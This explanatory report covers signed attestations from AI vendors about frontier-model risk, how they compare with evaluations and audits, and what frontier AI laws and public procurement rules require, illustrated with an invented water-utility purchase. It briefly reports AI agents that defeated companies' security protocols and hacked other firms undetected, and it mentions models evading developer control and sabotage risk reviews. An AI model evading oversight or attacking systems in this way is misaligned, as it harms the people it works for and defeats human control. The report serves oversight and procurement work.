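# Attestations from AI vendors about frontier-model risk: what they should say, how they differ from audits, and what evidence buyers can ask for

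## What an attestation is and who is involved

An attestation about frontier-model risk is a signed statement in which a named person at an AI vendor affirms that certain facts about a model were true on a given date. The facts cover how the company assessed severe risks, what its tests found, and how it would withhold, roll back or constrain the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. Some laws also define the risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help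 with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a water utility buys an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. The agent reads pump and pressure data, drafts maintenance orders and proposes new settings for an operator to approve. A water-software company sells the agent, but another company trained the language model inside it and rents out access to that model. Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance*, from December 2026, describes a similar product in development, a platform that will link a utility's operating data to generative models able to act under human supervision. Current use in the sector seems more limited. At DC Water, in Washington, nearly 70% of employees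 use AI tools, mostly for repetitive office work, according to the American Water Works Association's *An AI series* (2026).

The utility can see the screen, the contract and whatever the agent does in a trial. It can't see most of what bears on severe risk, often including the model's weights, the system prompt and confidential test prompts. The weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep them secret, partly because anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the vendor or developer places before each exchange, usually hidden from the user. Confidential test prompts are the questions and tasks testers use to check a model for dangerous abilities. Testers keep them private because a published question can end up in the next model's training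 data, which makes it useless as a test, and because some questions would help an attacker.

The main public document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and limits. A card for the underlying model will not describe the water company's agent, though, and few agents have a card of their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only four had an agent-specific system card. The index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. It counted only what companies had made public or told the researchers by email, so some agents may have had tests that it doesn't list, but the practical effect for a buyer is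 much the same.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cyber-defence agency CISA and eight partner agencies urge operators of industrial control systems to demand explicit details of a product's AI features and information about the supply chain of its models, including where they run. The agencies say vendors should also disclose any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They add that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments.

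### The parts of an attestation

No regulator or standards body appears to have published an official form for this kind of attestation. The seven parts described here (subject, claim, criterion, date, evidence, signatory and consequence) are this report's synthesis, and much of the vocabulary comes from accounting. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard from the US board that oversees auditors of listed companies, distinguishes between the subject matter, the assertion about it, the criteria for judging it, and the party responsible for it.

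Vendors often first answer a question about risk with some version of "we test rigorously", which is too vague for anyone to show to be false. A more specific claim can also be impossible to check. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build their own agents, cites a penetration test (a simulated break-in) by a firm called PacketLabs, but Staufer and colleagues found no methodology or results. The test may have been excellent, but a buyer cannot tell whether it covered the agent's behaviour at all.

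A checkable version for the water utility might read as follows, with invented names and numbers:

> On 14 September 2026 the developer finished testing Model M version 4.1, which runs in PumpAssist 3.2, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. With its safeguards off and without PumpAssist's tools, the model completed 11 of 40 tasks in the developer's intrusion test. The developer's frontier AI framework of 1 June 2026 requires stronger safeguards at 20 tasks. The utility's security officer may, on request, read the results in section 5 of the test report of 20 September.

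The subject of this attestation is a numbered version of a model in a numbered version of a product. "Our AI" would be too vague, because a result for version 4.1 may not hold for 4.2. The developer also admits that it tested the bare model and not the agent. This matters because safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model's capabilities, and Staufer and colleagues point out that few published evaluations test all of these together.

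The claim is that the model completed 11 tasks, fewer than the criterion of 20. Without the criterion, the number means very little. Under the PCAOB standard, criteria should be free from bias, measurable, relevant, and complete enough to include anything that would change the conclusion. An accountant should decline the work if the criteria are so vague that competent people could not ordinarily get reasonably consistent measurements from them, and "rigorously" would surely fail that test. Measurable criteria can still differ. In the standard's example, one company might judge customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint, and another by how many customers bought again within three months. These two measures could easily give opposite results for the same company, so the utility should also ask who chose 20 and why. Often the developer chose it in its frontier AI framework,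 which is its published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

An attestation's date can be a single moment, such as when a test was finished, or a period, as in "we monitored for misuse from July to September". The date also limits how long a buyer should rely on the statement, which goes out of date as fast as an independent auditor's conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models, the surrounding software changes and people start using the system differently.

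Evidence means a reference to a specific record, with its date and terms of access. The reference is useful even if the buyer never reads the record, because an auditor or a court can later ask for that exact record and compare it with the claim.

It is hard to decide who should sign. An executive at the water-software company has probably never seen the developer's test records, and an unqualified signature on somebody else's test results is worth little. Accountants meet a similar problem. Under the PCAOB standard, the responsible party must accept responsibility for its assertion and may not base it solely on the outside accountant's procedures. Applied to AI, that suggests two honest arrangements. The developer can sign for the facts about the model and the vendor for the facts about the product. Or the vendor can sign alone, stating that it relies on what the developer told it in writing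 on a certain date, and what it did to check.

Finally, a false statement can have legal consequences. An act of the Illinois General Assembly bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the act gives buyers no right of their own to sue. The ban applies to companies that train frontier models, so a vendor that only rents access to one seems to fall outside it. The act leaves other legal remedies intact, so the utility's most direct protection is whatever it writes into the purchase contract.

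### Who is involved

Six kinds of party have some part in the purchase, and each sees a different portion of the facts.

| Role | What it usually knows | What it usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trained the model | Weights, training, full test results, its own reasons for release | How the utility has connected and supervised the agent |
| Vendor: sells the agent | Its own system prompt, tools, product tests and logs | Details of the developer's tests beyond what the developer shares |
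| Buyer: the utility | Its plant, its staff, and what a wrong command would do | Weights, hidden prompts, unpublished results |
| Outside evaluator: tests the model | Its own methods and findings, for the version it received | The developer's other findings, and whether the released version differs |
| Auditor: examines the company's claims and practices | Non-public records within the agreed scope | Matters outside that scope, and changes after the work ends |
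| Regulator: enforces the law | The reports and incident notices that the law requires | The details of most individual purchases |

One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and vendor of ChatGPT Agent, so a buyer can put every question to it. More often, knowledge is split between companies. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or can see what the other contributes. Industrial sites may have yet another party, and CISA tells operators to define responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the supplier of the control equipment and any integrator or managed service provider. A utility that questions only the company that bills it may get sincere answers that are partly guesses about what the other companies contributed.

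Evaluators and auditors have different roles, though people often confuse them. An evaluator typically tests a model and reports how it performed. An auditor uses confidential material to check whether the company's claims are true, and reaches its own conclusion. The distinction affects how far buyers can rely on a phrase like "independently tested", because Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. An attestation that mentions an outside evaluator should therefore name it and state who set the scope.

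Regulators may hold information that a buyer would want. An act of the Illinois General Assembly requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having grounds to believe one has occurred. Large developers must also send the agency summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, by default every three months. The act exempts both kinds of report from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so a records request will not produce them. The utility has to ask the vendor directly whether any reported incident involved the model it is buying.

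### Two other meanings of the word

In accounting, a certified public accountant does the attesting. The accountant examines or reviews something for which another party is responsible, or carries out agreed procedures on it, and issues a report. The company's own declaration is called an "assertion", a usage that *Appendix B Definitions of Terms*, a glossary to the profession's newer attestation standards, retains. A vendor that replies "yes, we have an attestation" may therefore mean a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Such a report is useful, but it is unlikely to cover whether the model can help someone attack a network. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms mostly define safety in terms of compliance and data security, so buyers can expect this answer often.

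In computer security, an attestation can also be a statement signed by a machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a general scheme in which a device produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. In one example close to the utility's situation, equipment that controls a power grid or a hazardous chemical process accepts commands only from a device that can show it is uncompromised and within policy. This kind of attestation can establish which software is running, but not whether anyone assessed that software for severe risks or what they found.

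A buyer who asks only for "an attestation" could therefore receive any of three quite different things. It is safer to ask for a statement signed by a named company officer and to list the subjects it must cover.

### Why the statement covers three subjects

Those subjects are the risk assessment, the evaluation results, and the procedures for withholding, rolling back or constraining the model. Withholding a model means delaying or refusing its release to some or all users. Rolling it back means replacing the version in service with an earlier one. Constraining it means keeping it running with fewer functions, users, tools or permissions.

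Frontier-model risk matters to a water utility for two reasons. First, a model that is good at breaking into networks poses a different problem beside a control system than in a marketing department. Second, if the developer discovers a serious danger, it may withdraw the model or cut off some of its tools for every customer at once, including a utility that did nothing wrong and had come to depend on the agent.

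A vendor that attests to only two of the three subjects leaves a gap. Without the risk assessment, the utility may learn that the model has a cyber score of 11 out of 40, but not whether anyone considered an agent acting outside its instructions in a plant. Without the results, the vendor can truthfully describe a careful assessment and sound procedures while omitting alarming numbers. Without the procedures, the utility has a decent picture of the danger in September, but when a new test in November finds that the model can complete 25 tasks, it doesn't know who decides what to do, how soon they act, or whether they warn customers first.

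Buyers will probably have to press hardest on the procedures for rolling a model back or restricting it after release. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to produce a transparency report with each new frontier model, which may form part of a system card. The report has to summarise the risk assessments and their results, but it has no separate item for these procedures. CISA advises operators to keep control over when AI features are on or off, and to have failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual operation. The less notice the vendor commits to give of a rollback or restriction, the faster the utility's staff must be able to make that switch.

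## What laws and public buyers already require vendors to state

The law already requires some companies to put in writing part of what the water utility wants. Frontier-model laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to publish or file reports about severe risks. The US federal government also requires companies that sell it AI to disclose certain information, and California is developing similar rules. The frontier-model laws cover the right subject, but they mostly give a buyer only what the public can read. Under the purchasing rules, vendors have duties to the buyer, though mostly about data, bias and illegal content.

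### Reports that developers must publish or file

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of the three state laws to take effect. Since 1 January 2026 it has required large developers to adopt safety frameworks, report publicly on how they manage risk and tell the state about certain critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Executive Order N-5-26*. New York has since rewritten its RAISE Act, and Illinois passed its act in the summer of 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws use the same training threshold, the same revenue threshold for large developers and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

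| Rule | What the developer must state | Who receives it | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A frontier AI framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | The public; the state receives incident reports | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Much the same | The public; the state receives incident reports | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
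| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much the same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | The public; the state receives incident reports and an ownership statement | No, most duties start 1 January 2027, the framework and audit a year later |
| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | A model report with test results and the reasons for release | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes, for companies that signed the code |

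The Illinois General Assembly's text requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this is product information, but the restrictions can matter a good deal. If the developer's terms rule out use with industrial control equipment, the utility needs to know before it buys an agent that proposes pump settings.

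Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its own framework for that model. The act doesn't specify how detailed these summaries must be. The developer of the invented Model M could report that the model completed 11 of 40 intrusion tasks with its safeguards off, or that it "remained below our threshold for cyber risk". Either statement would arguably count as a summary of the result, but the second leaves out nearly everything that made the sample attestation checkable.

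The act requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". That should make it easier for a buyer to search reports and notice when a developer changes one. But the act sets no common list of fields, units or tests, so two developers can both comply and publish results that can't be compared. Developers may also redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A buyer can use that description to ask for the missing part under a confidentiality agreement.

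According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, the Illinois duties take effect in two stages, most of them on 1 January 2027. The transparency report has no separate start date, so it seems to belong to the first stage. But the summaries cover assessments made under a frontier AI framework, which Illinois won't require until 2028. This gap probably matters little in practice, because California already requires a framework from large developers. In December 2026, though, a vendor can't truthfully cite compliance with the Illinois act as evidence, because the act doesn't bind anyone yet.

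Even a full report may not match the product the buyer is considering. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and each developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial, so Model M might go from version 4.1 to 4.2 without a new report. The utility also has to know which model the agent contains before it can look up the report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier rules, points out that SB 53 and RAISE put duties only on model developers. The water-software company therefore has no duty under either law to name the model or pass the report on. The Illinois definition counts the computing used for fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular job) together with the original training run. Its wording leaves unclear whether a vendor that fine-tunes a frontier model would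 become a frontier developer itself.

The reports also cover a narrower set of dangers than the utility faces. If an operator approved a bad pump setting and a town lost water for two days, the incident would almost certainly fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A transparency report can therefore be complete and accurate without addressing the failure that the utility's engineers consider most likely.

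The EU's model report is fuller, but few people see it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits them to give the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time they put the model on the market, with a short grace period in some cases. The report describes the model, the risks the developer identified, the safeguards, and the evaluation results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

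The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and name foreseeable conditions that would undermine that reasoning. American transparency reports have no equivalent item. The utility could write those conditions into its contract as events that the vendor must report, but the full report goes to the AI Office, and developers publish a summary only as far as the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies over them was due to start in August 2026.

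The EU's AI Act requires developers to give companies that build a model into their own AI systems documentation about the model's capabilities and limits. If the water-software company sells its agent in Europe, it can ask the developer for these documents. Because the utility only uses the finished agent, it isn't entitled to them, but it can ask whether the vendor requested them and what they contained.

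### Objections to the frontier laws

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard. Both descriptions seem fair for a developer, because the laws share definitions but differ in their agencies, their employee protections and Illinois's audit requirement. These differences matter less to a buyer, since a developer can probably write one transparency report that satisfies all three states. The utility can ask for that report by name, wherever the utility is located.

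A more serious objection is that developers choose their own thresholds, run or commission their own tests, and summarise their own results. California's government has come to accept much of this criticism. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) whether the state should require independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file. The order refers to AI agents that worked to defeat AI companies' security protocols and to hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

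Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations that followed two months later. They propose that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that independent bodies should test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified procedures for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law, but less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the governor who signed it was seeking outside checks on the reports made under it. A buyer therefore has good reason not to treat a published report as settled fact.

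### What public buyers ask for

California has come close to explicitly requiring attestations from vendors. *Executive Order N-5-26*, from March 2026, directed the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards for protecting public safety and preventing misuse of their technology. The order names three subjects: illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models that display harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but the list is open-ended and "public safety" is broad enough for the departments to add severe risks.

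The departments had 120 days, which ran out on 28 July. They don't appear to have published any recommendations by early December, although they may have sent some to the governor privately. So far, the order gives vendors nothing to sign. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it legally modest because it orders recommendations, which may or may not end up in contracts. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) adds that opponents may challenge the eventual requirements as "onerous" under a federal executive order. The phrase "attest to and explain" is still worth borrowing, because making a vendor explain its safeguards, rather than just tick a box to attest that it has them, gives the buyer something to question.

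Federal agencies take their general rules on buying AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, traces how these rules reach contracts. She explains that one executive order led OMB to issue guidance on using and acquiring AI. The acquisition guidance, from April 2025, deals largely with matters such as data ownership, dependence on a single vendor and the use of government data for training. Another order, on "woke AI", led to a December 2025 memo on "Unbiased AI Principles", which tells agencies buying language models to obtain at least an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs.

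The memo's purpose is to show whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, but it can also bring information on severe risks into a purchase file, since a system card may contain those results. Agencies have already turned the principles into binding terms. The Department of Energy treats compliance as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, according to Tillipman, and its clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. A false certification on a material point, in this case about bias, can expose a contractor to a claim under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. This sanction is much stronger than those available to most buyers.

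The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, has the most detailed contract language. Its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that contracting officers can use before the agency finishes a formal regulation, so the text may still change.

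Much of the clause protects government data, but some parts are close to what a frontier-risk attestation would cover. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes its outputs less accurate (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own automated tests, including for safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. To show compliance, contractors must, among other things, collect attestations from their subcontractors, but these cover the duties in the clause, not dangerous capabilities.

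Those duties may not reach the company that trained the model. The clause extends to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate AI, but the final version counts a company as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. That seems to cover a developer that runs the model on its own servers and receives each request, but not one that published its weights for the vendor to run elsewhere, even though that developer may know far more than the vendor about what the model can do. Nvidia argued for this approach during the consultation, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The approach is reasonable for a rule about data, but it works badly for severe risk because the model's developer holds most of the evidence.

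If the water utility were a federal agency, it would hear about weaker guardrails within a week, could run its own tests, and could stop using the agent at any time. But under the clause, as Wiley and Will describe it, the utility would have no right to learn that Model M completed 11 intrusion tasks, what threshold the developer had set, or who would decide on a rollback. The clause is a useful model for a contract's notice and suspension terms. For the risk assessment and the results, the utility would do better to borrow from the frontier laws and ask for more detail than they require.

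Critics of the GSA clause have mostly focused on politics and vagueness. Earlier drafts listed the "unbiased AI principles" in full. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of that language. The final text still lets the government ask for documentation and testing methods tied to those principles and test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject companies whose output they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version gave officials less room to do this than the drafts had, but still some.

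BSA, a software industry group, had a more technical complaint about the June draft. It objected to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" and wanted the government to use widely available evaluation methods. The final clause still lets the government test for "other factors" that it chooses, so the complaint probably still applies. The same problem affects any buyer that wants to test a model itself, because a vendor can't sign a statement that its product meets a standard it has never seen. The vendor can only state what it tested and what it found, and agree separately to the buyer's tests.

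### How a preference becomes a requirement

Federal contract terms can reach companies that have no federal contracts. If a water-software company has even one customer with a federal contract, that customer may pass its obligations on to the company, which then asks the AI developer for the same assurances. Tillipman argues that this makes purchasing a powerful way to regulate AI even when no law compels a developer to act.

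Tillipman distinguishes two ways to put a preference into a purchase: a floor, which a bidder must meet to win, and a discriminator, which is optional but earns a bidder a better score. She thinks the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour to win points before anyone has announced a mandate. Once most serious bidders comply, an agency can easily turn the preference into a floor.

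The utility could use both. It might reject any bid that lacks a signed statement naming the model, its version and the date of its last severe-risk tests, since a competent vendor should be able to find those out. It might then award extra points to a vendor that arranges for the utility's security officer to read the developer's test report. Requiring that access from every bidder would be risky in a small market, because it could exclude every water specialist that lacks influence over the developer of its model, or tempt some of them to attest to things they don't know.

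Tillipman describes three routes from preference to mandate:

- **Congress writes it into purchasing law.** Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act made agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document conformance, and private buyers began to ask for the same documents.
- **The executive branch turns policy into contract rules.** FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, began as OMB guidance. It became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later put it into law.
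- **Individual officials and contractors ask for it.** A contracting officer can make participation in a testing scheme a scoring factor, or a main contractor can demand it from suppliers, with no general rule at all.

This history only partly supports her argument. FedRAMP became a requirement, as did CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for its contractors, but two cases can't show how often voluntary schemes become mandatory. Tillipman herself mentions that industry pushback narrowed CMMC and slowed it for years. Her account is more convincing about the mechanism than about its speed. Agencies generally lack the staff and equipment to test a frontier model themselves, so they have a strong reason to rely on any available central test.

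Her main concern is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether to designate the model a "covered frontier model", based partly on a classified benchmark. The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence. OpenAI said within days that it would take part.

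Tillipman describes the "covered" designation as closer to a classified risk label than to government approval, because it means the government has judged the model capable enough to need special handling. A vendor might still present it as approval. If a vendor says a model "went through the federal process," the utility learns that officials had access to the model, but little about what they found. The utility may well encounter a covered model, because the order also directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

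Some technology leaders feared that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, or that the voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, and the final version cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay confidential but objects to classifying the threshold too. Without it, companies and buyers can't tell what the designation means, and a company that loses business over it has no remedy under the order.

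She would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, publish a common method and let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing. The NSA would add classified details about threats. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. A week after the president signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they implemented the order. If the pause continues, buyers will lose one of the few sources of information about these models that doesn't come from vendors.

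OpenAI has proposed going further than a voluntary scheme. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) argues that representative government, not private companies alone, should decide how society manages frontier risks. It also calls for reliable public information about how companies develop, evaluate and deploy frontier AI. The proposal would reportedly ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a government evaluation. The ban would be a floor in Tillipman's sense, and a fairly blunt one. OpenAI would find the requirement easier to meet than a new competitor would, because it has had a testing agreement with CAISI or its predecessor since 2024. However, the blueprint says a framework should avoid locking today's industry structure into law.

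The value of such a floor would depend on what counts as an evaluation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which appears to be a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, examines a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The institute also questions the plan to create a market of private assessors, since with roughly five frontier developers the government might do the work faster and more independently itself. A vendor could then truthfully attest that its developer had met every federal requirement even though nobody had finished testing the model. The utility would need to ask whether CAISI completed its evaluation before release, which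 version it tested, and whether the developer will share the findings.

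## Choosing between a signed statement and an audit

Suppose the water-software company gives the utility a signed statement that Model M crossed no capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In this invented example, the developer set the threshold at 20 of 40 intrusion tasks, and the model completed 11. The utility can rely on the signed statement alone, or it can ask whether anyone outside the software company and the developer has checked the claim.

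An outside check could mean testing the model, reviewing the developer's written argument that the risk is acceptable, or auditing the company. Each takes longer than getting a signed statement, and each catches different errors.

### One claim, checked four ways

With only the signed statement, the utility knows that a named officer stands behind the figure of 11. But the claim could be sincere and still wrong if the developer's testers put too little effort into elicitation (getting the model to perform at its best).

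An outside evaluator would run its own tasks. Suppose it gives the model better tools, and the model completes 16 of 40 tasks of similar difficulty. That is still below 20, but by a much smaller margin than the developer's figure. The evaluator usually cannot see whether the developer followed its own rules when it released the model.

A reviewer of the risk argument starts with the document in which the developer explains why 11 tasks means the danger is low. The reviewer asks whether the tasks resemble real attacks and whether the conclusion follows from the results. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members include leading developers, calls this a holistic review and notes two limits. Documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work under stress, and a reviewer who does no hands-on testing is less likely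 to find new ways around them.

An auditor would ask for the records behind the figure. These might include the logs of every test run (in case the model passed 20 in a run that nobody reported), the record of the release decision, and evidence that customers have the version the developer tested. The auditor might conclude that the developer ran its tests as described and followed its framework. The utility would still learn nothing about PumpAssist, the vendor's product, unless the audit covered it.

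| | Vendor's own statement | Outside test | Review of the risk argument | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who concludes | The vendor or developer | The evaluator | The reviewer | The auditor |
| What they see | The company's own records | The model, sometimes with safeguards off | The argument, some unpublished evidence, answers to questions | Unredacted records, and at deeper levels logs, staff and systems |
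| Standard applied | The developer's framework | The evaluator's own tests | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | A law, the framework or an agreed standard |
| Who usually pays | The company | The developer, a government or donors | The developer or donors | The developer |
| How long it stays current | Until the model or its safeguards change | Until the version changes | Until a new model or new evidence overtakes the argument | Days or weeks for model behaviour, perhaps a year for company practices |
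| What it leaves unchecked | Everything the company got wrong or left out | Company practices, and often whether the released version is the same | Whether the records behind the document are accurate | Anything outside the scope, often including the buyer's product |

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had to tell readers how far to trust a conclusion. The most relevant standards are the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial accounts. Both distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance.

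For reasonable assurance, which the AICPA calls an examination, an accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. The opinion on Model M might read, "In our opinion, the developer's statement is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, which the AICPA calls a review, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk of error and gives a negative conclusion, such as "Nothing came to our attention that suggests the statement is materially wrong." An accountant who asked few questions can truthfully give the negative conclusion, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the positive one, so the utility needs to know what work the accountant did.

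The standards also distinguish a check on one date from a check over a period, and SOC 2 reports, which many software companies already have, come in both forms. A Type 1 report gives an accountant's opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked throughout a period, often six months or a year.

Suppose Model M's developer requires a safety officer to approve every new version. A Type 1 report as of 1 October would be clean because the rule exists and is well designed. But between April and September, the developer released five versions and skipped the approval for two of them. A Type 2 examination of that period should find the missing approvals if the accountant's sample includes at least one of those two versions. A buyer who cares about whether a developer follows its framework should therefore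 ask for evidence over a period. The score of 11 needs only a date because it describes a single test.

### What an outside review of a threshold claim found

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has checked a real claim of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research and development. Anthropic concluded that the model was neither able to do this nor very close to it, and that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

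Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, and summaries of follow-up conversations with staff. These showed that the result was weaker than it sounded. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold. Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined a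 separate Anthropic document about the same model, notes that three had called it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

One of the five never directly answered the question about the actual threshold, but Anthropic had counted that person with the rest. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but the mistake favoured the company, and a buyer with only the published sentence could not have found it.

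METR also disputed whether the threshold was the right one. A model that can't fully automate AI research might still do all the engineering and experiments while people choose the direction, and that alone could speed up progress enough to create the dangers Anthropic had in mind. A vendor can therefore truthfully state that no threshold was crossed while the risk the threshold was supposed to catch is already growing. An auditor who only checks compliance with a framework would probably not raise this point.

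METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. That reasoning is sensible for a model already on sale, but METR could not have used it on release day, when a careful buyer most wants an answer.

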